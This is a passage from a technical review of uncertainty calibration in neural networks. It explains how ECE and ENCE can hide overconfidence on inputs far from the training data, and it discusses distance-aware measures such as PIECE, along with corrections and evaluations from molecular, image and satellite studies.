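| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it determines the answer when there is only one observation. Setting α to 0 then gives a probability of 1 with a standard deviation of 0, which is complete certainty. Setting α to 1 gives a probability of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

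The estimate is unbiased only if α is 0, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true probability only in that case. If the true probability is 0.8 and each experiment has one observation, the estimate with α = 0 is 1 in 80 percent of experiments and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.8. With α = 1, it averages 0.6. Grefsrud and colleagues define perfect calibration as agreement with the true probability and treat bias as a departure from it. They conclude that a model can't be unbiased and also return to 0.5 where it has no data. They consider bias desirable outside the data and think testers should assess calibration and behavior outside the data separately.

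Caution and calibration conflict in fewer cases if calibration is defined as in ECE. Suppose the true probabilities of class 1 at different locations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among locations where the only observation so far belongs to class 1, the next outcome will also belong to class 1 in two thirds of them. The cautious estimate of 0.67 is then perfectly calibrated, while the unbiased estimate of 1 is too high by 0.33. So caution conflicts with calibration only if the prior doesn't match the problems the model is used on. In the tails of data set B, one class dominated, so a prior centered on 0.5 was a poor match.

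The networks behaved as if α were 0. Grefsrud and colleagues mention this interpretation but caution against relying on it, because nobody chose that prior and other things could explain the result, such as the approximations in the methods or the piecewise-linear form of ReLU networks.

### Why averages over a test set hide the tails

Scores for a whole test set mostly reflect its common inputs. In the study's two main data sets, only about one test point in twenty lay in the tail, so poor calibration there had little effect on the overall scores. The points with radii of 80 or more weren't in the test set, so no score on that set could reflect the networks' false confidence at those points.

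Errors in the tail can also cancel out completely. Suppose a two-class classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.99:

| | Number of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 990 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Far | 10 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The classifier is no more accurate than a coin flip on far inputs, yet its confidence is close to 100% on each of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is still zero, because it is slightly underconfident on near inputs, and there are 99 times as many of those, so the two errors cancel.

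ENCE has the same weakness. If a regression model predicts an error size of 1 everywhere, and the true size is 3 for 1 percent of the inputs and 0.96 for the rest, ENCE is again zero. Using more bins doesn't help, because both measures separate far inputs from near ones only if the model gives them different confidence or uncertainty. These measures are therefore most likely to miss a problem in the tail when the model is about as certain on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, which is the failure a distance test is meant to detect.

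In the classifier example, log loss does reflect the poor predictions on the ten far inputs. It is 0.056, compared with 0.038 for the best possible predictions, and the far inputs account for 42 percent of it. But a tester would see only the total, which is the same as for a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time at every distance.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that measures averaged over a test set don't directly assess whether the uncertainty is right for an individual input. Averaging over smaller groups comes closer, if the tester groups inputs by something other than the model's own confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide inputs with similar confidence into regions of the input space and compare the share of positive outcomes in each. The differences between regions give a lower bound on the grouping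 loss. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably when the test data came from a different source than the training data. In the classifier example, splitting the inputs by distance would reveal the gap between a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.495.

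## Can calibration be measured separately at each distance?

A tester who has labels for both near and far inputs can measure calibration separately at each distance. They group the test inputs by distance from the training data and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. This can reveal errors that cancel out in expected calibration error (ECE).

### Overconfidence in sparse regions

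Many image classifiers are more overconfident on unusual images than on typical ones. Xiong, Deng and colleagues call this proximity bias in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). A model has no proximity bias if predictions with the same stated confidence are equally accurate at every distance.

The measure of an image's isolation was its average distance to the 10 nearest images in a held-out set, computed using features from the model's last hidden layer. The held-out images came from the same source as the training data, so they could stand in for it. A proximity score, exp(−average distance), is close to 1 in crowded regions and close to 0 in sparse ones.

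The researchers examined 504 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of image models. For each model, they divided the test images into five equal groups by proximity and compared the most isolated group with the least isolated one. Models tend to be less confident on isolated images, so the researchers paired images from the two groups whose confidence differed by no more than 0.05. The paired groups differed significantly in accuracy for over 80 percent of the models, or 72 percent after correcting for multiple tests. Most models were less accurate on the isolated images. The gap tended to be larger in more accurate models, and among these it was larger in transformers than in convolutional networks.

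These tests show that proximity bias is common, but not that it is large. With 10,000 independent images per group and an accuracy of 80 percent, even a gap of 1.1 percentage points would be statistically significant. The pairing also probably counted many images more than once, since a fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 10,000. Counting images repeatedly would make the differences look more significant than they are.

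A model with proximity bias, meaning it is more overconfident on isolated inputs, can still pass a distance test, because its confidence can fall with distance without falling far enough. Xiong and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy both fell as images became more isolated, but at different rates. Overfitting may be the cause. On isolated images, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on the training set than on the validation set, compared with 0.6 points on images in crowded regions. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the bias, which makes sense because it applies the same constant to every input.

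*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) found that fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with class names, tended to be more confident and worse calibrated when a class name was far from the text used in fine-tuning. Such a model would also fail a test of whether uncertainty grows with distance. Temperature scaling made the problem worse.

### A calibration error that accounts for distance

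To measure errors that cancel out in ECE, Xiong and colleagues proposed the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE). It groups predictions by confidence, as ECE does, and then divides each of these groups by proximity:

PIECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In their example, a model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7, and the test inputs fall into two equally large groups:

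| Proximity | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (isolated) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 (crowded) | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |

ECE treats all these predictions as one group. Their average accuracy is 0.7, the same as their confidence, so ECE is 0. PIECE takes the absolute gap in each group before averaging, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The proof that PIECE is never smaller than ECE generalizes this example. At each confidence level, ECE averages the gaps over all distances and then takes the absolute value, while PIECE takes the absolute values before averaging. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. ECE and PIECE are equal only if, at each confidence level, no gap is positive at one distance and negative at another.

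PIECE therefore exceeds ECE when errors cancel, but proximity bias can occur even when they don't. If the accuracies in the example were 0.5 and 0.6, the model would be more overconfident on isolated inputs, but ECE and PIECE would both be 0.15. PIECE also doesn't show which inputs the model is overconfident on, since swapping the two accuracies in the table would leave PIECE at 0.2.

The proof doesn't depend on distance either, so the inequality holds for any grouping variable. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a more general measure, the partitioned calibration error, which allows any grouping by confidence or features and can average over several groupings.

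With a limited test set, even random groups make PIECE larger than ECE. Xiong and colleagues used 15 confidence levels and 10 proximity levels, which divide 25,000 ImageNet test images into 150 groups of about 167. If a group is perfectly calibrated and has an accuracy of 0.8, its average gap from chance alone is

√(2/π) × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 167) = 0.025

With only the 15 confidence groups, it would be 0.008. The table shows their results, in percent, for four ImageNet models after recalibration with a form of isotonic regression.

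| Model | ECE | PIECE |
|---|---|---|
| BeiT | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1.11 | 3.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.03 | 1.98 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 1.77 |

Chance could explain much of the difference between the two columns for every model except MLP-Mixer. The amount depends on the model's confidence, since chance alone produces an average gap of only 0.6 percentage points in a group with 99 percent accuracy. The review of calibration metrics also warns that tests based on such binned estimates reject well-calibrated models too often.

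A shuffle test can separate proximity bias from noise. The tester shuffles the distances among predictions with similar confidence, recomputes PIECE, and repeats this many times. If the original PIECE is higher than almost all the shuffled values, accuracy at a given confidence probably depends on distance.

The clearest example of cancellation comes from 50,000 sketches of ImageNet classes. Xiong and colleagues recalibrated a large vision transformer on ordinary photographs with the same isotonic method, then tested it on the sketches. Its PIECE was 4.24 percent, but its ECE was 0.28 percent because errors at different distances canceled out. Chance is unlikely to explain the high PIECE, since perfectly calibrated predictions with 333 sketches per group would give at most about 2.2 percent on average.

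### Calibration around every input

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration around each input. It compares the predicted class probabilities with the class frequencies among nearby inputs, giving closer neighbors more weight. A model is locally calibrated with tolerance ε if the absolute differences, summed over the classes, are at most ε at every input. For example, if a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.8 but the weighted share of neighbors in class A is 0.6, each class differs by 0.2 and the sum is 0.4.

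Local calibration limits proximity bias. Take two groups of inputs with similar confidence, one in a crowded region and one in a sparse region. For each of C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|frequency₁ − frequency₂| ≤ 2ε + √(2 ln(4C/δ) / n) + |confidence₁ − confidence₂|

Frequency is the share of a group that belongs to the class, confidence is the average probability the model gives that class, and n is the size of the smaller group. The tolerance ε appears twice because frequency and confidence can differ by up to that amount in each group. The square root allows for chance, and the last term allows for any remaining difference in confidence between the groups.

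Barbera and colleagues state this bound for the sum of the differences over all classes, but they prove it for only one class at a time. The sum can be much larger. With 1,000 equally common classes and 10,000 inputs per group, chance alone produces a total difference of about 0.36, while the square root is only 0.05.

Smaller groups do not always give a tighter bound. Dividing the inputs more finely by confidence reduces the last term, but it leaves fewer inputs in each group, which increases the square root. With 10 classes and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.04 for groups of 10,000 inputs, 0.12 for groups of 1,000 and 0.37 for groups of 100. Both terms vanish only with unlimited data, which leaves 2ε. The size of the neighborhood in the definition of local calibration involves a similar trade-off, because a small neighborhood contains few labels and a large one includes inputs that may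 have little in common.

Grouping by distance or density also ignores location. Barbera and colleagues give an example of two regions with the same density. The model predicts a probability of 0.6 in both, but the true frequencies are 0.55 and 0.65. If the regions are equally large, a correction that uses only confidence and density leaves both predictions at 0.6. PIECE would be zero here because it would put both regions in the same group.

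To improve local calibration, the researchers train a small network on top of an existing classifier. The network learns new features and probabilities together, so that the probabilities match the class frequencies among neighbors. On CIFAR-10 images, this method's average local calibration error was 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the next-best method. Its ECE was 0.0048, slightly worse than the best method's 0.0037. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results don't show whether the method stays calibrated on images from elsewhere.

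### Corrections that use distance or density

Temperature scaling can take distance into account if each input has its own temperature. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, propose density-aware calibration, which sets

temperature(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

where s₁ to s_L are the distances from x to its k-th nearest training point in the features of L different layers. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so a larger distance never lowers the temperature. Suppose a two-class model has scores of 4 and 0. Its confidence is 0.98 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.73 at 4, while the predicted class stays the same.

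The method learns its weights from labeled validation data from the same source as the training data, so it needs no examples of shifted inputs. Tomani and colleagues tested it on images with 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Adding it to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 4.47 to 3.48 percent for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and from 11.54 to 6.49 percent for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100. Most other combinations also improved, but in one the ECE rose from 11.02 to 15.01 percent. Ranking improved less. For a DenseNet-169 with temperature scaling, the AUROC for separating new classes from familiar ones rose from 0.849 to 0.855.

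ProCal, the correction that Xiong and colleagues propose, uses held-out labels to estimate how often predictions with a given confidence and proximity are correct. One version uses smooth density estimates. The other divides predictions into groups and shifts their confidence:

new confidence = old confidence + λ × (group accuracy − average group confidence)

The researchers set λ to 0.5. In the PIECE example, this lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 for isolated inputs and raises it to 0.8 for crowded ones, which halves PIECE from 0.2 to 0.1. Setting λ to 1 would remove the error if the group accuracies were exact, but it would add noise to the predictions in small groups.

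On the sketches, ProCal lowered PIECE from 4.24 to 2.73 percent but raised ECE from 0.28 to 1.22 percent, probably because the remaining errors canceled out less. A tester who looked only at ECE would have rejected a correction that made confidence more accurate at each distance.

A correction can lower PIECE without using distance, because PIECE also includes ordinary calibration error. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, temperature scaling alone lowered the PIECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 8.91 to 5.46 percent. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) also ignores distance and fits its corrections to whether each prediction was correct. Its best method overall reduced average ECE to between 0.43 and 0.80 percent for six families of ImageNet classifiers, but a low ECE doesn't guarantee a low PIECE.

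These corrections need different things at test time:

| Method | Needed for each new input |
|---|---|
| Density-aware calibration | Stored training features and a neighbor search in several layers |
| ProCal | Stored features of held-out images and one neighbor search |
| Local calibration network | Only the additional network |

The neighbor search can be fast. In the ImageNet experiments with ProCal, it took 0.04 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.6 milliseconds for the classifier. But storing the features can be a problem on small devices.

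A density model can replace the stored features. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns the density of the features, to adjust the confidence of each detection according to how unusual its features are. It also rescales the predicted variances, so this kind of correction works for regression as well as classification.

A correction fitted only to familiar data has to extrapolate to more distant inputs, and the fluorine and iron experiments by Dale and colleagues showed that this is risky. Checking whether the correction works on those inputs requires labels for them.

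### Calibration curves by distance

A calibration curve by distance plots average confidence and accuracy for each group of distances. For regression, the tester plots the predicted and actual error sizes instead. Suppose a tester has labels for 1,000 inputs:

| Distance | Inputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | 95 percent interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 700 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
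| Middle | 200 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Far | 80 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Farthest | 20 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

Overall, confidence and accuracy are close. In the far group, confidence is 13 percentage points higher than accuracy and lies outside the interval, so the model is probably overconfident there. The gap is slightly larger in the farthest group, but that group has only 20 inputs, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

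The choice of groups affects what the tester can detect. With ten groups of 100 inputs, the far and farthest inputs would share a group with an average confidence of 0.77, an accuracy of 0.64 and an interval of 0.54 to 0.73. The overconfidence would be clear, but the tester couldn't tell whether it gets worse at the greatest distances. Groups of equal width in distance would keep the farthest inputs separate but put few of them in each group. The tester should fix the groups before seeing the labels, since moving a boundary can make a gap appear or disappear. They should also expect some false alarms, because even with ten perfectly calibrated groups, the chance that at least one 95 percent interval misses the true accuracy is about 40 percent.

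Labeling more far inputs solves this problem better than changing the groups. Estimating an accuracy of about 0.6 to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 labels. If only 2 percent of inputs are in the farthest group, a random sample would need about 18,500 labeled inputs to include 370 from that group. Measuring distance doesn't require labels, so the tester can find the far inputs first and label only those. To estimate overall accuracy from such a sample, the tester has to weight each group by its share of ordinary inputs.

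A rank statistic would not detect the overconfidence in the table, because average confidence falls from each group to the next. The curve shows how large the gap between confidence and accuracy is, whether the model is over- or underconfident, and at what distance the gap starts.

A rank statistic needs no labels, so a tester can compute it on thousands of inputs far from the training data, even when labeling a few hundred would be too expensive. It also compares individual inputs, while the curve shows only averages.

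Calibration is also a poor measure for inputs from classes the model wasn't trained on. Every prediction on these inputs is wrong, so perfect calibration would require a confidence of zero. But a classifier whose probabilities add up to 1 must give at least one of its K classes a probability of 1/K or more (0.5 with two classes). A rank statistic can still show whether the model is more uncertain about these inputs than about familiar ones.

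## Do methods that pass distance tests also do well on calibration?

A method's result on a distance test is a poor predictor of its calibration, and vice versa. In a study of molecules that included both kinds of test, networks with low calibration error had uncertainties almost unrelated to distance on one of two data sets. The scores that followed distance most closely were in arbitrary units, so calibration measures did not apply to them. Results from other studies are less clear, and a few methods do fairly well on both kinds of test.

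### Four scores for the same molecular models

*Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues, 2023) compared uncertainty methods on two properties that matter for battery design, solubility in water and redox potential, which measures how readily a molecule gains or loses electrons. The solubility data were 17,149 laboratory measurements, and the redox data were 77,547 values from quantum-mechanical calculations. The study tested two kinds of neural network, one that takes computed descriptors of the molecule as input and one that takes a graph of its atoms and bonds. It also tested gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

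They gave each method up to four scores:

- ENCE, on molecules held out at random
- the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error size, on the same held-out molecules
- the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and distance from the training data
- the Spearman correlation between the rise in uncertainty and the rise in error when one group of molecules is missing from training

To compute the distance correlation, Yin and colleagues drew molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database. They compared each molecule's fingerprint with the fingerprints of a random subset of the training molecules and recorded the highest similarity. They then resampled the PubChem molecules to spread these similarities evenly between 0 and 1, which keeps one common range of distances from dominating the score.

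| Method | Model | Solubility: ENCE | Solubility: distance correlation | Redox: ENCE | Redox: distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Trees | 0.098 | −0.191 | 0.524 | 0.296 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Descriptor | 1.585 | −0.219 | 1.742 | 0.329 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Graph | 1.951 | −0.091 | 1.428 | 0.346 |
| Ensemble | Descriptor | 2.349 | −0.099 | 1.730 | 0.407 |
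| Ensemble | Graph | 2.830 | −0.145 | 2.417 | 0.405 |
| Evidential | Descriptor | 1.147 | 0.103 | 7.441 | 0.103 |
| Evidential | Graph | 0.457 | 0.207 | 2.718 | 0.389 |
| Mean-variance | Descriptor | 0.278 | −0.037 | 0.273 | 0.278 |
| Mean-variance | Graph | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.230 |
| Boosting on network features | Descriptor | 0.366 | −0.371 | 0.455 | 0.165 |
| Boosting on network features | Graph | 0.126 | −0.352 | 0.466 | −0.118 |
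| Fingerprint distance | None | – | 0.965 | – | – |
| Embedding distance | None | – | 0.500 | – | 0.578 |

A mean-variance network predicts both a value and a variance. Training it with log loss pushes the variance toward the expected squared error, which is close to what ENCE measures, so its low ENCE is expected. But this variance is an aleatoric estimate, which doesn't have to rise with distance. Its correlation with distance was near zero on solubility (−0.037 and 0.035) but higher on redox potential (0.278 and 0.230).

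The ensembles had much higher ENCE, with values above 1, which only overconfidence can produce. If every bin was overconfident, the descriptor-network ensemble's errors on solubility were on average 3.3 times as large as predicted. This is partly because Yin and colleagues measured uncertainty only by the spread of the networks' predictions, which leaves out measurement noise. Rescaling the uncertainties would probably lower ENCE a lot without affecting the distance correlation.

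The ensembles' uncertainty fell slightly with distance on solubility, but on redox potential it rose more consistently than the uncertainty from any other method that used a model's predictions. The redox training molecules came from PubChem, like the test molecules, but the study doesn't show whether this explains the difference.

Yin and colleagues correlated the four scores with each other across methods and found little agreement overall. The table also shows little agreement between calibration and distance scores. Across the 11 combinations that have an ENCE, the Spearman correlation between the two scores' rankings is −0.06 for solubility and −0.40 for redox potential. A positive value would mean that better-calibrated methods also followed distance better. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation based on 11 pairs would have a standard deviation of 0.32, so neither value shows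 a clear relation.

The ENCE and distance scores also come from different molecules. The study measured ENCE on held-out molecules from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the mean-variance networks stayed calibrated on distant ones.

### When the test and the method use the same distance

The fingerprint distance scored 0.965 mainly because the test compared one distance with another. The method reports a new molecule's average distance to the three most similar training molecules, and the test ranks molecules by fingerprint similarity to the training data. Neither uses the network's predictions, so the score is the same whichever network the method accompanies. The small gap between 0.965 and 1 probably comes from details such as the use of three neighbors instead of one. The paper describes the method's input as molecular descriptors in one place and as fingerprints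 in another. If the method used descriptors, the two distances were less alike, though evidently still close.

The embedding version also averages the distance to three neighbors, but it compares features that a separate pretrained network computes for each molecule. Its Spearman correlation with fingerprint distance was 0.500 on solubility. Because Spearman correlation is symmetric, using embedding distance in the test instead would have reversed the ranking of the two methods, with the embedding method scoring close to 1 and the fingerprint method only about 0.5.

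Even an embedding score, which is purely a distance measured in another reasonable way, reached only 0.578 on redox potential. The ensembles' 0.41 is therefore less poor than it looks next to 0.965.

A fair comparison needs a distance that none of the methods uses. Switching between a molecule's fingerprint and its descriptors may not be enough, because both come from its structure. A method's score under its own distance can still be used to check that the software works.

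### Does distance predict where errors grow?

Yin and colleagues' fourth score avoids the circularity because it compares uncertainty with the models' actual errors. They sorted the molecules along each of the three main directions in which the descriptors vary and split them into five equal groups per direction. They then retrained the models 15 times, leaving out one group each time, and measured how much the error and the uncertainty rose for the test molecules in the missing group.

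On solubility, the rise in fingerprint distance correlated with the rise in error at 0.857 for the descriptor network, 0.693 for the graph network and 0.546 for gradient boosting. The embedding distance did almost as well, at 0.818, 0.679 and 0.539. Correlations between 15 pairs of unrelated values have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the highest results are unlikely to be due to chance. The other methods were inconsistent. On redox potential, for example, Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.814 with the descriptor network and −0.461 with the graph network.

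When the researchers instead formed the groups with a standard chemical clustering method, the fingerprint distance scored only 0.600, 0.400 and 0.300. With only five clusters, a score of 0.6 or more occurs by chance about one time in six, so this check neither confirms nor refutes the first result.

Distance was much less useful for ranking errors among familiar molecules. Its correlation with error size on the held-out molecules was between 0.12 and 0.20, compared with 0.38 for mean-variance descriptor networks and only 0.04 and 0.03 for mean-variance graph networks. Across the methods, the scores for the two kinds of network had a correlation of −0.66, so methods that ranked errors well with one kind tended to rank them badly with the other.

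The researchers also tested whether the uncertainties help choose new training data. They left one group out of training, then added molecules, giving uncertain ones a higher chance of selection. Selecting by embedding distance reduced the error on the missing group by 0.21 to 0.42 percent more than random selection, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 percent for uncertainties from the models. The size of the gain on the missing group had a correlation of 0.89 with the method's distance correlation, based on at most eight combinations of method, model and property. Even the largest gain is tiny. Choosing only molecules from the missing group, which is impossible in practice, reduced the error by 1.6 to 2.1 percent.

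A follow-up by the same group suggests that a method's usefulness on distant inputs depends on its training data. In *Out-of-distribution evaluation of active learning pipelines for molecular property prediction*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2026) used evidential uncertainty to choose PubChem molecules for training a model of solvation energy, the energy change when a molecule dissolves. When the model started from a random sample of molecules, its error was 0.1 kilocalories per mole lower than with random choice. When it started from the same number of molecules containing only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, the advantage was half as large. They attribute the smaller advantage to worse uncertainty estimates from the less diverse data.

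### Single-pass methods on gradually shifted images

In 2021, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tested image models using methods, including distance-based ones, that estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single pass through one network. It concluded that these methods detect out-of-distribution images well but are poorly calibrated when images shift gradually.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label each pixel of midday street scenes from a driving simulator, then tested them on scenes with a progressively lower sun and heavier rain.

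The study measured "calibration" by the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, along with a related score, because most of these methods don't return probabilities. ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so it can't be applied directly to a distance of 37 or a log density of −300. This is a good reason to avoid ECE, but the AUROC measures only how well uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, not whether its size is right. The study is therefore evidence about error detection, not about calibration in the usual sense.

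The table shows AUROCs for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for the driving scenes. The first two columns measure how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. The last two measure how well it separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and from CIFAR-100 images.

| Method | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, driving scenes | Novelty, house numbers | Novelty, CIFAR-100 |
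|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's entropy | 0.782 | 0.854 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.744 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | – | 0.992 | 0.921 |

DUQ measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class center. DDU, MIR and DCU estimate the density of the training features. To prevent feature collapse, DDU uses spectral normalization, MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, and DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart.

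MIR and DCU fit the paper's conclusion best. Both detected novel images about as well as the ensemble or better, but they were little better than an ordinary classifier at detecting errors. DDU did badly at both in this experiment, so it doesn't fit this pattern. SNGP did well at both. It consistently beat ordinary entropy on the corrupted photographs, but the two were practically tied on the driving scenes, although the paper reports a consistent advantage for SNGP.

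DDU's error detection is probably weak because a density score ignores the prediction. A photograph that could show either a cat or a dog may resemble many training images, so its density is high even though the classifier is likely to get it wrong. SNGP calculates its uncertainty from the class scores, so it can respond to such ambiguity as well as to distance. DDU's result is more striking because the researchers pooled all severities with the clean images. Most errors occur on heavily corrupted images, so even a score that only measured severity would have ranked many errors correctly.

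They also varied how strongly they constrained the features. If uncertainty were informative because the features preserve distances, stronger constraints should have helped. On rotated handwritten digits, a stronger constraint clearly improved the ranking of errors only for MIR, which is not designed to preserve distances.

### Methods designed to do both

One response is to make the distance depend on whether the model is right. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), which summarizes the training data with a small set of learned centers and uses an input's expected distance from them as the measure of uncertainty. DAB represents each input as a probability distribution in the feature space, so the distance compares distributions instead of points.

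A single network can be good at detecting both novel inputs and its own errors. On CIFAR-10, DAB detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.970 and 0.916 for an ensemble of five networks. Its AUROC for detecting its own errors on ordinary test images was 0.930, close to the ensemble's 0.951 and above SNGP's 0.897.

How well the rankings for error detection and novelty detection agree may also depend on how unusual the novel images are. Across the six methods in this comparison, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.71 for the similar CIFAR-100 images and 0.14 for the very different house numbers. Six methods are too few to be confident in this difference, and DDU's low score of 0.632 comes from the entropy of its predictions, not its density score.

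DAB also beat an ensemble at detecting both errors and novel images on ImageNet, but it used a different version for each task. To detect novel images, Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained the centers to represent all the training images. To detect errors, they trained the centers to represent only the training images that the network classified correctly, and pushed the misclassified ones away. The error-detection version can therefore treat a difficult training image as far away. This improves error detection but makes the version a less faithful measure of distance, because distance awareness is defined by distance from the whole training set.

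These results depend heavily on the setup. For example, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.981 when it used a larger network, compared with 0.663 in the 2021 study.

Another response is to use labeled data to convert distance into a predicted error size, which calibration measures can then assess. Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials*, did this for a network that predicts the energy of molecules on catalyst surfaces. They computed the distance between a new structure's features and those of the training structures. They used about 25,000 familiar structures to fit a straight line from distance to error size, then tested the line on unfamiliar structures.

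To measure calibration, they grouped predictions into 20 bins by predicted error, as in ENCE, and compared predicted with actual error in each bin. They scored the agreement with R², which is 1 when the agreement is perfect and negative when the predictions fit worse than a constant would. They also divided each error by its predicted size and calculated the variance of the results, which should be 1.

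| Method | R² | Variance of error divided by predicted size (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.952 | 1.13 to 1.79 |
| Best ensemble | 0.905 | 1.42 to 2.57 |
| Mean-variance output | 0.849 | 1.66 to 2.46 |
| Separate network that predicts the error | 0.331 | 3.38 to 4.47 |

Every method was overconfident on the unfamiliar structures, but the distance-based method was the least so, with errors typically 6 to 34 percent larger than predicted. So a distance-based method can be the best calibrated on new inputs, as long as errors grow with distance. In one example, the researchers added more and more oxygen atoms to a platinum surface, although the network's training data only included surfaces with one added molecule. The predicted error rose smoothly, and the actual error followed the same general trend.

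This success depended heavily on the choice of features. Musielewicz and colleagues tried 20 versions of the distance, and R² ranged from −14.7 to 0.952. The worst version used features that change when the structure is rotated, and the best used features from a less accurate network than the one making the predictions. They picked the best version by its results on the test set, which probably makes it look better than it is. Distance also ranked errors less well than an ensemble trained on different subsets of the data, with a Spearman correlation with error size of 0.468 compared with the ensemble's 0.585.

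### Comparisons from 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tests how a Gaussian process output layer affects calibration as satellite images become gradually cloudier. The study kept the weights of 16 pretrained image networks fixed, trained small output layers on four classification data sets, and then added artificial clouds at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at the third level and 0.15 at the fifth.

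With an ordinary linear output layer, the networks became badly overconfident, with ECEs from 0.32 to 0.82 at the highest level. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the signed calibration error (average confidence minus accuracy) under severe cloud, with comparable accuracy. But it also tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The Gaussian process seems to have lowered its confidence more on cloudy images than on clear ones. A layer that was equally less confident about every image could produce a similar pattern, but probably not all of it. If the two layers are equally accurate on clear images, their average confidence there can differ by at most about 0.14, the sum of their calibration errors. On cloudy images, halving an average error of at least 0.32 takes a drop in confidence of 0.16 or more. A distance test would have shown this difference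 directly, but Lehmann and colleagues did not run one.

Their Gaussian process also differs from the standard distance-aware one. They first tried a kernel in which similarity fades with distance, but the fits were unstable, so they switched to a linear kernel. With a linear kernel, the mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to an input's distance from the origin of the feature space. Take two classes and suppose that both equal r at distance r. In the formula that combines the two, with the usual λ = π/8, the probability of the favored class is

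logistic(r / √(1 + 0.39r²))

The predicted probability is 0.70 at r = 1 and 0.82 at r = 5, and it never exceeds 0.83. With an ordinary linear layer and the same mean score, it would approach 1. The Gaussian process limits false confidence far from the data, but its prediction does not return to one half as it would with a radial basis function kernel.

Two standard remedies, temperature scaling and ensembles of output layers, helped less. After temperature scaling fitted on clear images, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images still had an average ECE of 0.40 at the third cloud level. Ensembles of output layers helped somewhat at that level but made calibration worse for one network at the highest level.

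The study also links miscalibration to features that barely respond to a shift. Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar each network's features, taken as a set, remained when they corrupted the images. In all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity, networks whose features changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE. The median correlation was 0.39, and the correlation was statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations. This pattern resembles feature collapse. A network called Panopticon was a clear exception, because its features changed little but it made the fewest confident errors.

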